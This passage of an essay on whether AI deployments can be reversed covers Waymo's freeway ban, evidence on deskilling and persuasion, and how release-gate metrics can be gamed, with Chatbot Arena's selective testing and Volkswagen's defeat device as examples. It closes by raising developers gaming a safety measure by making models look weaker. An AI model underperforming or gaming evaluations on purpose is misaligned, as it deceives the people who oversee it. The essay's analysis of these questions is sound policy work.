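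*Robust Technology Regulation*, an earlier paper by Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), considers harms that come as rare disasters. Each year without a disaster makes the firm a little more confident, so it can remain just confident enough to continue when society would want it to stop. Under a simple tax with no cap, there is no limit to how bad the worst case can be. This is a reason not to rely only on a tax like the one Acemoglu and Lensman propose, although a tax might still do better than a cap in ordinary conditions.

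All these results assume that scale can never fall. That is reasonable for knowledge and for open weights, but often wrong for hosted models. When a system is easy to withdraw, people have less reason to scale slowly, as in Gans's model. The theorems do not show that a speed limit is better than a reversibility gate, because they assume that nothing is reversible and so leave out what the gate would measure.

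Koh and Sanguanmoo also assume that the regulator wants what is best for society and can observe and control the scale of the technology. They leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how anyone would enforce them. For AI, it is not even clear how to measure scale. A model that moves money for 100 companies could do more damage than one that gives recipes to a million people.

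A regulator could combine the two ideas, with a tight cap on systems that are hard to withdraw and a loose one on systems that are easy to withdraw. The theorems do not cover this combination, but the hospital example illustrates the trade-off. Suppose the group has ten equal departments and only two may use the model for the first six months. A fault would then produce about a fifth as many wrong referrals, and the group's capacity without the model would fall by 15 referrals a day instead of 75. Staff in the other eight departments would still know the old method and could help retrain their colleagues. But the group would also give up 400 extra referrals a day, or about 73,000 over the six months. The cap is worthwhile only if a serious fault is fairly likely or would do great damage.

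For open weights, a speed limit can work only before publication. OpenAI, for example, released the largest version of its early model GPT-2 only 264 days after announcing it. Giving selected defenders early access works similarly if they act quickly. With the rates in Commey's main example, a defender has a 70 per cent chance of putting protection in place within a year and before attackers find a substitute. With slower defenders and much faster attackers, the chance falls to 11 per cent.

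### Limits on scope: Waymo's freeway pause

Regulators can also limit where a system operates, as California did in November 2026 with the driverless taxi company Waymo. On 5 November three of its cars drove into an active construction zone on a freeway near San Francisco. The next day another tried to get past police cars holding back traffic. On 11 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. According to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026), the company stopped its freeway rides that same day in all five areas that had them, including three outside California's control (Phoenix, Miami and Austin).

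The rest of the service continued. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that Waymo runs driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas, and Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports more than half a million rides a week on city streets. Waymo also kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, so it could keep learning about the fault after withdrawing the freeway service.

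Stopping every ride might have done more harm than good. Waymo calculates that, over 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that it is hard to draw firm conclusions from these figures because the software and cars keep changing. The overall figure also does not show how safe the cars are on freeways, where the DMV found the problem.

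California gained the power to order a partial withdrawal only in April 2026. Before then, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the DMV could only suspend or revoke a company's permit. By June 2026 it had done so to only two companies. Serious failures may have been rare, but a regulator is also likely to hesitate when its only sanction would close a whole service.

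The DMV's dealings with Cruise, another driverless taxi company, support the second explanation. In August 2023, after Cruise cars had blocked emergency crews and one had collided with a fire engine, the DMV let Cruise keep its permit under a voluntary agreement to halve its fleet. That October a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet. The DMV revoked the permit after claims that Cruise had misrepresented the crash, and the company never regained permission to run cars without a driver.

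California's new rules for autonomous vehicles let the DMV restrict a fleet's size and the places, speeds and weather in which it operates, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). They also slow entry to the market, because a company must test its cars for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to offer a commercial service.

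A partial withdrawal is also easier to lift, but regulators can lift it too soon. Waymo had already paused its freeway rides in May after similar incidents. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported their return in late July. By November, the cars were driving into construction zones again, so the checks before the return had clearly not established that Waymo had fixed the fault. The DMV now wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

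Waymo's scope was easy to limit because freeways have clear boundaries, one company controls all the cars, and passengers can get home some other way. The hospital group would find it harder to stop using its model for urgent referrals while keeping it for routine ones, because the booking and staffing systems use both. Before release, a gate could require the developer to switch off one function at a time and check whether the connected systems still work.

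## Skills and beliefs that withdrawal does not restore

Switching off an AI model does not restore skills that people have lost through using it, or reverse changes in their political views. California could keep Waymo's cars off freeways because a car's effects stay mostly where it drives, whereas a model's effects remain with the people who used it.

The second serious objection to a reversibility gate is that withdrawing a system does not restore people's skills or beliefs. Suppose the hospital group passes every test. It can end access within an hour, the connected systems keep working, and staff can still handle 1,000 referrals a day by hand. These tests don't measure whether its junior doctors have learned to judge a difficult case alone, or whether patients who asked the model about vaccines now think differently about them.

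Four kinds of effect could outlast a model:

- **Lost skills:** people can no longer do something they used to do.
- **Skills never learned:** newcomers do not acquire an ability that earlier staff had.
- **Changed beliefs:** people keep opinions that they formed by talking to the model.
- **Reduced variety:** people who use the same model produce work or ideas that are more alike.

The evidence that these effects last is much better for some of them than for others.

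### Lost skills

The best-known study concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) compared how well doctors performed colonoscopies without AI before and after their clinics introduced it.

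The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the study, which covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres and 1,443 examinations without AI. In the three months before AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. In the next three months, when they used AI for some patients, they did so in 22.4 per cent of the 648 examinations without it. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

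If AI caused the whole fall, about 39 of those 648 patients had adenomas that the doctors missed but would have found a few months earlier. Retraining the doctors would not help these patients, who would need to be examined again.

But the researchers did not assign AI at random, so a different mix of patients, the season or some other trend could explain part of the difference. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

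A Norwegian trial came closer to testing withdrawal. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI, with AI and after its removal. They counted the colonoscopies in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
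|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after AI was removed than before it was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues suggest the Polish doctors' loss may have been temporary, because Budzyń's team tested them while they were still using AI for other patients. That would strengthen the case for a gate, since it would mean skills return once the model is gone.

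The trial does not establish this, however, because it found no loss from which the doctors could recover. The experienced doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, and may not have relied on it much. Their results do not rule out a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, almost as large as the one in Poland. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

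A third study had similar findings to the Norwegian one. Pedersen and colleagues describe work by Okumura and others, who followed doctors for three years and found that their detection rates without AI did not fall. The doctors who were already good improved faster. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring, but over three years the doctors could have improved for other reasons.

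There is therefore very little direct evidence that people recover a skill they lost to AI. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, argues that lost skill should be the easiest kind of damage to repair, because the remedy is to bring back the practice that AI displaced. The accounting firm's staff did recover this way, but it took a lot of work, and the system they had given up was an ordinary program, not AI.

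People can also do worse without AI before they have had time to forget anything. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave adults a series of fraction problems. Some had an AI assistant that already had the answers. After 10 to 15 minutes, the researchers removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems.

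In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57 per cent of the last three problems and skipped more of them than people who never had it, who solved 74 per cent. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems, and weaker participants could avoid exclusion by using the AI. In a second experiment, they selected participants with a test taken before anyone had AI. The gap shrank to 71 against 77 per cent, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

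People don't forget fractions in a quarter of an hour, so the participants had probably practised less or become less willing to make an effort for a flat payment. In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked for answers did worst, at 65 per cent, while those who asked for hints scored 76 per cent, about the same as people without AI. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. If a release gate uses a reversal drill held on the first morning without a model, the result may partly reflect annoyance. Repeating the test after a week or two would show how much of the loss remains.

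### Skills never learned

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 software developers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used. Half of the developers had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work, reports that the AI group scored 50 per cent on average and the developers without AI scored 67 per cent. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The largest gap in scores was in debugging, or finding out why code fails, probably because the developers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them.

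Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the participants at work. Four people who handed everything to the AI averaged 39 per cent on the quiz. Seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65 per cent, nearly the same as the group without AI, and took only a few minutes longer than the four who delegated. These groups are tiny. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so the trial cannot show whether the lower scorers would have caught up after a month on the job.

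Longer studies give mixed results. Riva, La Rocca and colleagues (2026), in *When AI performs, what remains?*, review several of them:

- **School mathematics:** Nearly 1,000 students practised with or without an AI model. Unrestricted access raised practice grades by 48 per cent but lowered marks by 17 per cent in a later exam without AI. A version that gave hints instead of solutions avoided most of the harm.
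- **Patent law:** In a three-month experiment with 133 lawyers, AI improved juniors' drafts more than seniors'. On a later task without AI, the seniors did better than colleagues who had not had it, and the juniors on average did not.
- **Customer support:** A company introduced an AI assistant to 5,172 agents in stages. When the system went down, agents who had been using it kept part of their gain in speed.

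The outages at the support company served as unplanned reversal drills. They provide some of the best evidence that AI can leave people more capable than they were before. The company had trained the assistant on its best agents' replies, and newer agents may have improved by picking up those agents' methods.

An experiment with students also found a benefit from using AI. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an essay on it. Those allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on a test taken without it, and were still 5.1 points ahead a week later. They were also more likely to cheat on the first test, which could account for up to a third of the first gain. Everyone spent about the same time studying, whereas outside a laboratory many students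 use AI to study less.

In a colonoscopy study, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who trained with AI later did better on measures of quality, but the study was retrospective and included only six doctors.

These studies suggest that people learn less when AI does the work for them, and may learn more when it explains things. A product's design can push users either way. In the *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) experiment, feedback that made people think about when to ask for help brought their unaided scores close to, but not above, those of people who had no AI.

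A gate may fail to detect the loss of a skill that newcomers never learn, because no individual gets worse. Suppose the hospital group's 50 clerks can each handle 20 referrals a day by hand, and none of them loses any skill. A fifth of the clerks leave each year, and their replacements, who have always had the model, can handle only 10. After two years, 32 of the original clerks remain and 18 are new, so capacity without the model has fallen from 1,000 referrals a day to 820. A test that followed the same clerks over time would show no loss. The lost capacity would also be harder to restore than if clerks had forgotten the skill, since the new clerks would have to learn it from scratch with fewer experienced colleagues to teach them.

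### How long persuasion lasts

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) followed people for longer than earlier studies of AI persuasion. British adults rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI model or a human who tried to persuade them, and then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The AI models were more persuasive than every group of people they were compared with, including world-champion debaters.

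In September 2026, 5 to 10 months after the conversations, the researchers asked 2,782 participants for their views again. AI had at first shifted these participants' opinions by 12.9 points more than a chat on a neutral subject. The remaining effect was 1.9 points (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. In a separate experiment, AI had persuaded people to give more to charity, but about four and a half months later the researchers detected no effect on a new decision to donate.

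So most of the change disappears by itself. An earlier paper, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg and others, 2025), found that between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained after one month. If the effect kept shrinking by 60 per cent every month, almost none would remain after ten months, yet the later study found that about a seventh did. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and issues, but it suggests that most of the effect fades quickly and a small part fades slowly.

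These experiments may overstate how much a normal deployment changes beliefs, because the researchers told the models to persuade. They may also understate it, because each follow-up measured the effect of a brief exposure, and many people talk to the same model every day for years. Nobody has published a follow-up of people who used a model daily and then lost access to it.

### A loop between a model and its users

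A model could also entrench beliefs without anyone trying to persuade. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) describes a loop in which developers train a model on what people write, people adopt some of its views, and developers train the next version on what those people then write.

In the mathematical version, an AI model and a group of people all estimate the same unknown number. Each person collects some evidence, tells the model what they believe, and receives an estimate that combines everyone's beliefs. People treat this estimate as independent evidence, although it already includes what they told the model. They therefore count their own opinion twice, become more confident, and report their increased confidence to the model, which passes it on to everyone else.

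Let *N* be the number of participants, including the model. Let λ₁ be the weight the model gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the model's, where a weight of 1 means as much as one's own. Each trip round the loop multiplies the recycled confidence by

(*N* − 1) λ₁ λ₂.

With 100 people and both weights at 0.08, the multiplier is 0.64, so recycled confidence shrinks with each trip round the loop and fresh evidence eventually leads everyone to the truth. With both weights at 0.12, the multiplier is 1.44, and recycled confidence grows 38-fold in ten trips. Fresh evidence arrives only at a steady rate, so the recycled confidence outweighs it and the group becomes certain of whatever its early estimates happened to suggest. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group has no chance of settling on the truth when the multiplier is above 1.

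How easy the threshold is to cross depends on how the model weighs a large group. If it took an average, so that 100 people together counted as much as one, λ₁ would be 0.01 and the multiplier would be λ₂. People would then get stuck only if they trusted the model more than their own judgement. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust in each individual tends to fall as a group grows, and that fact-checking and other independent sources of knowledge make people less likely to get stuck.

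The equations keep each person's own evidence separate from what the model has told them and combine the two afresh in every round. If the model were withdrawn, everyone would therefore return to their own evidence in a single step. Real people rarely remember where each of their opinions came from, and lasting damage after withdrawal depends on this forgetting, which the equations leave out. The damage could also persist through text, because the next model may learn from what people wrote under the influence of the last one.

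Qiu and colleagues looked for the loop in two places. They first had 100 simulated people, each played by a small language model, consult a simulated authority about four controversial questions. In every run, the group's views ended up close together at an extreme position. This shows how language models behave when told to trust an authority, but people may behave quite differently.

They then analysed a year of real conversations between about 167,000 users and versions of ChatGPT. On their main measure, the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages began to fall faster, or rise more slowly, after each of three model version changes. But over the whole year, variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety, but only two results were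 statistically significant. They describe the evidence as preliminary and say they do not know why the drops occurred.

### Sameness in writing and ideas

The idea that people's work stays more alike after they stop using AI comes mainly from one small experiment. In *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024), 61 college students did creative tasks over seven days, some of them with ChatGPT. The students who used it were more creative while they had access, but fell back to their starting level on days 7 and 30, when they had to work without it. Their ideas also became more alike, and stayed that way after they lost access.

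Later work gives this only indirect support. Riva and colleagues describe an experiment in which story ideas from GPT-4 made writers' stories more creative but also more similar to one another. In another experiment, paying people for originality restored some of the variety. Both experiments measured similarity at the end of the task, so they show that AI can make work more alike but not whether the effect lasts.

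Contractor and Reyes tested students again after a week and found no lasting sameness. The students' essays were no more alike with AI than without it. The AI group's first essays had shorter sentences and simpler words, but these differences faded when the same students wrote alone. The students used AI once, for an essay, whereas participants in the 2024 experiment used it for days to come up with ideas, so this was not a repeat of that experiment. Still, lasting sameness is the least well supported of the four effects, and refusing a deployment because of it would be a mistake.

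Greater agreement among people who use AI is not always a loss. In an experiment with 1,500 people that Riva and colleagues cite, talking to a model brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together and made their answers more accurate on questions that had a right answer.

### Why a test before release would miss these effects

An effect can be too small to notice in one person and still matter across a population. Suppose a model lowers some skill by 0.05 standard deviations, which would move an average person from the 50th percentile to the 48th. If about 2.3 per cent of people were previously below the minimum level for some job, about 2.6 per cent would be below it afterwards. Among 100 million users, that is roughly 280,000 more people.

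To detect a difference of *d* standard deviations between two equal groups, a trial needs about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

people in each. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of finding a real effect. Since *d* is squared, halving the effect means testing four times as many people.

| Difference in standard deviations | Example | People needed in each group |
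|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | Shen and Tamkin's coding quiz | 29 |
| 0.27 | Contractor and Reyes's first test | 215 |
| 0.20 | Liu and colleagues' second experiment | about 390 |
| 0.05 | the diffuse effect above | about 6,300 |

A trial of the diffuse effect therefore needs about 12,600 people to complete it. The hospital trial in the earlier example, with two teams of ten clerks, could reliably detect only differences of about 1.25 standard deviations or larger.

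In practice the required sample would be larger, because some participants break the rules. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 per cent of the people told to work without AI used it anyway. After a stricter warning, about 25 per cent still did. If a quarter of the comparison group secretly uses the same model, the difference between the groups shrinks from 0.05 to 0.0375, and each group needs about 11,200 people. If 30 per cent of participants also drop out before the final test, the developer must recruit about 32,000. METR had a related problem with software developers who did not want to work without AI.

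Testing everyone at the start as well would roughly halve the number of people needed, if first scores correlate at 0.7 with last scores and the analysis adjusts for them. A developer with enough money could therefore detect an effect this small, provided the effect had already appeared.

Running a test for long enough is harder. In the staff-turnover example, the hospital group takes two years to lose 180 referrals a day of capacity, and no developer will hold a model back that long to see whether this happens. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that OpenAI checked for lasting persuasion by surveying people again one week after they had talked to the model's voice version, and by then little of the effect remained. That was a sensible test of a single conversation, but it could not have shown the effects of months of daily use.

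After release, researchers can study many users over a long period, but soon have nobody to compare them with. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes the resulting gap: controlled trials can measure learning but are too small, while companies' usage records are large enough but do not show what anyone has learned. Even a good comparison group today would consist mostly of people who use another AI model. A trial against that group measures the effect of adding one more model, which may be close to zero even if AI as a whole is changing people's skills a great deal. Similarly, withdrawing one model would do little to restore a skill if people switched to another.

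A slow effect is therefore likely to fail the timing condition, which requires people to detect a fault before the system becomes entrenched. Supporters of a gate have three replies.

### Staggered rollouts

A developer can release a model to groups in random order and compare those who have it with those still waiting. The customer-support company's rollout worked roughly like this. Qiu and colleagues argue that AI laboratories are well placed to run such experiments because they control who gets a new version and can observe users over long periods.

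The largest developers would have enough users to form a comparison group. Contractor and Reyes put ChatGPT's users at over 900 million a week, so delaying a new version for one in 10,000 of them would create a group of over 90,000. The developer would still have to persuade enough of them to take a test without AI.

Detecting a change in skill is harder when whole workplaces must switch together, because colleagues share managers and training and so resemble one another. If 5 per cent of the variation in a skill lies between workplaces and each has 100 staff, detecting a change of 0.05 standard deviations takes about six times as many people as it would if individuals switched separately, or roughly 370 workplaces in each group. A national health service might manage that, but a single hospital group could not. Detecting a change of 0.2 standard deviations would take only about 23 workplaces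 in each group.

A staggered rollout allows a comparison only while some people are still waiting for the model. A six-month delay can show the effects of six months of use, but a skill that takes two years to fade will appear unaffected. Making a group wait two years would deny its members the benefits of the model, and many would probably use another one instead. People in the waiting group also read what others write with AI, so comparing individuals will miss much of any effect on shared beliefs or variety. To measure those effects, a developer would have to compare whole schools, towns or countries.

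A staggered rollout is the best way to find out whether a model causes moderate changes in skill within a year or so. For instance, health services could settle much of the argument about AI's effect on colonoscopy skills by introducing AI at randomly chosen centres first and continuing to test doctors without it at every centre.

### Testing people without AI

The second reply is to test people regularly without the model, as Riva and colleagues recommend. These tests need no comparison group if the only aim is to find out whether an organisation could still do the work. The hospital group fails its limit when its capacity without the model drops below 900 referrals a day, and a gate can be based on that result without proof of whether the model, staff turnover or bad management caused the drop.

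Such tests have to include new staff, or they will miss skills those staff were never taught. They also have to be large. A clinic would need about 820 examinations without AI before the change and 820 after it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall as big as the one in Poland, from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. If a doctor did only 100 in each period, their rate could fall by up to about 16 percentage points before the test would reliably show it. Regular testing can therefore protect a large organisation's capacity, but is a poor way to judge individuals.

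It also gives people some of the practice they need to keep up a skill. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) sets out a procedure for testing people after AI help ends and points out that results depend heavily on the task and the comparison. A clerk who does well on 20 routine referrals may still have lost the ability to spot the rare dangerous one.

Unaided tests are of little use for assessing beliefs. People agree that a doctor's detection rate should rise, but not on how opinions about immigration should change. A regulator could measure whether users' opinions have become more alike or more extreme, but would still need a comparison group to know whether the model caused the change.

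### When a lasting change is a harm

The third reply is that every useful technology changes what people can do. Shen and Tamkin note that accounting software let professionals move from raw calculation to finding better tax strategies, and that factory robots turned manual workers into supervisors. Few people want those skills back, so a change can last without being a harm.

This is right, and it rules out any gate that counts every lost skill against a deployment. But the skills that matter for reversibility include both those people need to do the work if the model is withdrawn and those they need to notice its mistakes while using it. Debugging is of the second kind, so the large gap in Shen and Tamkin's quiz is more worrying than a similar gap in remembering command names would be.

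For the first kind, the value of keeping a skill depends on how likely people are to need it. In the earlier example, if each clerk works by hand one day in ten, the hospital group processes 50 fewer referrals a day, or about 18,000 fewer a year. If it lost the model after two years without practice, it would process about 41,000 fewer while the staff recovered. Even if practice prevented that whole loss, it would be worthwhile only if the chance of withdrawal were above about 45 per cent a year. But delays in a crisis may do far more harm than a slightly longer queue in normal times. If each referral lost in a crisis counted as much as ten lost in normal times, the threshold would fall to about 4.5 per cent. An organisation could reasonably let most skills go and maintain the few whose absence would be dangerous.

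The argument is weaker for beliefs. Whether a lasting belief helps or harms someone depends on whether it is true, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that people were poor at telling true claims from false ones. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did, and people who heard more false claims were hardly more likely to feel lied to. A regulator could check the accuracy of what a model tells people before its release, without waiting to see how long they believe it. Letting the regulator decide which of the resulting opinions should be reversible would give it a power over political belief that few people would want it to have.

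## How a deployment can look reversible on paper

A gate is only as good as its scores, and the people who supply the scores usually want the system to pass. The developer wants to sell it and the customer wants to keep it. A good score can mislead a regulator in three ways:

- **False reporting:** somebody knows that the score is wrong, or has arranged the test so that it will be.
- **Optimising the measure:** the score is accurate, but people raised it in ways that do not make the deployment easier to reverse.
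- **Decay:** the score was accurate when somebody measured it, and the deployment has changed since.

The hospital group's fall from 1,000 referrals a day to 700 was entirely due to decay, since nobody cheated. Fines for lying would not have prevented it. Frequent measurement would have caught it, but it does little against false reporting if the same people supply the figures each time.

### Goodhart's law

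In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once somebody relies on them for control. People now usually quote a broader version, that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms behind it: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

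The regressional variant comes from measurement error. A score is the true value plus some error, so deployments with very high scores tend to have had errors in their favour as well as high true values. Suppose true fallback capacity averages 85 per cent across applicants, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the test's error also has a standard deviation of 5 points. An applicant that scores 95 has an expected true capacity of 90. No imperfect measure avoids this, but *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as the variant that seems easiest to beat, because a regulator who knows the size of the error can correct for it.

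In the extremal variant, a relationship that holds in the ordinary range fails outside it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low when the wind is too strong for it. Similarly, a rehearsal that withdraws a model from 100 users may provide little evidence of how withdrawing it from a million would go.

In the causal variant, somebody changes the score without advancing the goal, as when a teacher alters pupils' marks. Training pupils in exam technique is a milder case. Hospital managers could train their clerks on the routine referrals that the drills use, which would raise the clerks' score without making them better at spotting a rare dangerous case.

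The adversarial variant involves a second party with its own aims. It best describes a gate because developers know which metrics the regulator will use, and they can game those metrics through any of the other three mechanisms. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a possibly untrue story that British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. The breeders did not need to lie because the dead cobras were real, and a developer could likewise defeat a gate with accurate figures.

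Gaming a metric can be worse than useless. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing a measure too far doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that the strong form is more likely when the measure is occasionally very far from the goal. A gate would cause this kind of harm if the hospital group moved its most experienced clerks from difficult cases to routine ones to pass its drills.

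In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) considers some distortion of metrics unavoidable. A realistic aim for a release gate is therefore to make gaming the metrics harder than keeping the deployment reversible.

### Passing the gate without becoming reversible

After two years the hospital group fails four of the five limits. It could pass all of them without becoming any easier to separate from its model:

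| Metric | Limit | True figure | Reported figure | How |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent systems | 5, in chains of up to 2 | 9, in chains of up to 4 | 3, in a chain of 1 | six systems get the output through a reseller |
| Fallback capacity | at least 90% | 70% | 100% | the plan lists 15 relief clerks whom nobody has hired |
| Restoration | 3 months, €100,000 | 9 months, €450,000 | none needed | the plan assumes the same 15 clerks |
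| Referrals nobody can recall | at most 20% | 60% | 10% | the figure dates from the first month |

The report of relief clerks is false, and an inspector could expose this by asking to meet them. The last figure was true when the group recorded it. Developers have a strong reason to prefer early figures, because most scores look good before anyone relies on the product. The remedy is to measure again at fixed dates and whenever use passes a set level, such as each doubling in the number of users.

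The reseller is harder to deal with, because the supplier may not know what its customers' customers have connected. A regulator could require resellers to report their own connections as a condition of access to the model. Even then, customers might find the count as hard as the Pentagon's contractors did.

The hospital group really can switch its model off within an hour. Another supplier might rehearse withdrawal on a demonstration copy, with ten test accounts and nothing connected to it, and record a time of four minutes. If the live system feeds other software that staff must disconnect first, withdrawal could take days, which only a rehearsal on the live system would reveal.

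A developer can also divide one large release into several small ones. Suppose the hospital group adopts a model in four stages, and each test compares staff capacity with the level just before that stage. If the staff lose 7.5 per cent of their remaining capacity at every stage, each stage scores 92.5 per cent and passes. After the fourth, capacity is 73 per cent of what it was at the start. To prevent this, the regulator should keep the first baseline for the whole series and decide for itself which releases belong together.

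The group could also manipulate the baseline. If it takes its "before" figure from a holiday week with 750 referrals a day, its present 700 is 93 per cent of that baseline. An average over the previous year's records would be much harder to manipulate.

A 30-day contract can similarly look easy to leave, but if it renews automatically, a customer could depend on the system for two years without ever committing to more than a month. A gate should count the time since continuous use began, not the length of the contract.

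### Selective testing on Chatbot Arena

AI developers already respond to measures in some of these ways. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Its rankings are very influential in the industry. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed records of two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers.

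"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that Chatbot Arena let some developers test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested ten in early 2025.

The team submitted two identical copies of one model to see what a developer could gain. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

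LMArena, which runs the site, rejected the criticism. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, it points out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the gap between them could be due to chance. It also states that any provider may submit as many private versions as the site has room for. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, LMArena called it "a positive thing" if such testing helps developers suit people's preferences.

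The gap could be due to chance, but selective publication exploits chance. Given the margins of error, each score has a standard error of about 11 points, so the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points above the true value on average. That is slightly more than the advantage that spanned four places in the experiment. Real versions differ from one another, so the gain could be larger, but how much larger is unclear because the paper's simulation figures are inconsistent. One passage reports a gain of about 100 points from ten versions, and another reports about 50 points from 20.

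The study has other limits. Singh and colleagues could not see the scores of Meta's private versions, so they cannot show how much Meta gained. Several of them work for Cohere, a competitor of the companies they criticise.

Selective testing would work just as well on a reversibility gate. Suppose the hospital group's true fallback capacity is 85 per cent, the required minimum is 90, and a drill's result has a standard error of 5 points. The group has a 16 per cent chance of passing a single drill. That chance rises to 82 per cent if it can hold ten drills and report only the best, but falls to about one in 1,000 if the regulator averages all ten. Singh and colleagues recommend that the site publish every score and limit each provider to perhaps three private versions at a time. A regulator could apply the first recommendation by requiring developers to register each drill before it begins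 and report every result.

The study also describes a way to raise a score without hiding anything. When the team increased the share of Arena conversations in a model's training data from zero to 70 per cent, its success rate on a test built from similar conversations rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but it improved little on other tasks. A hospital that practises only for its drills could likewise do better in them while improving little at handling other situations.

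Meta went further with Llama 4, entering a version on LMArena that people could not download. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena then added the downloadable version. Testing an off switch on a demonstration system has the same flaw, because the system tested is not the one people use.

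### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen's diesel cars are a well-known case of deliberate deception in an official test. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software that recognised an emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and the air pressure. The software ran the pollution controls in full during a test but weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide contained such software, and it pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States in 2017.

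The laboratory readings were correct and the cars did meet the limit on the test bench, so more frequent tests of the same kind, or better instruments, would have made no difference. Researchers at West Virginia University found the problem by putting portable equipment in three diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. In 2014 they reported that two of the cars, both Volkswagens, had exceeded the limit by a factor of 5 to 35. By then Volkswagen had been selling affected models for about five years.

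An announced reversal drill would have the same weakness as the test bench. A supplier that knew the date could bring in extra engineers, and a hospital could cancel leave and hire temporary clerks. The result would be accurate for a day the organisation had prepared for, but a regulator needs to know how it would manage without the model on an ordinary day.

### The dispute over perplexity

In late 2026 two AI companies disagreed about a measure that developers might game by making their models look worse than they are, rather than better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed perplexity as a shared yardstick for safety standards. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Developers would agree not to go below certain levels until they got better at understanding and monitoring their models.

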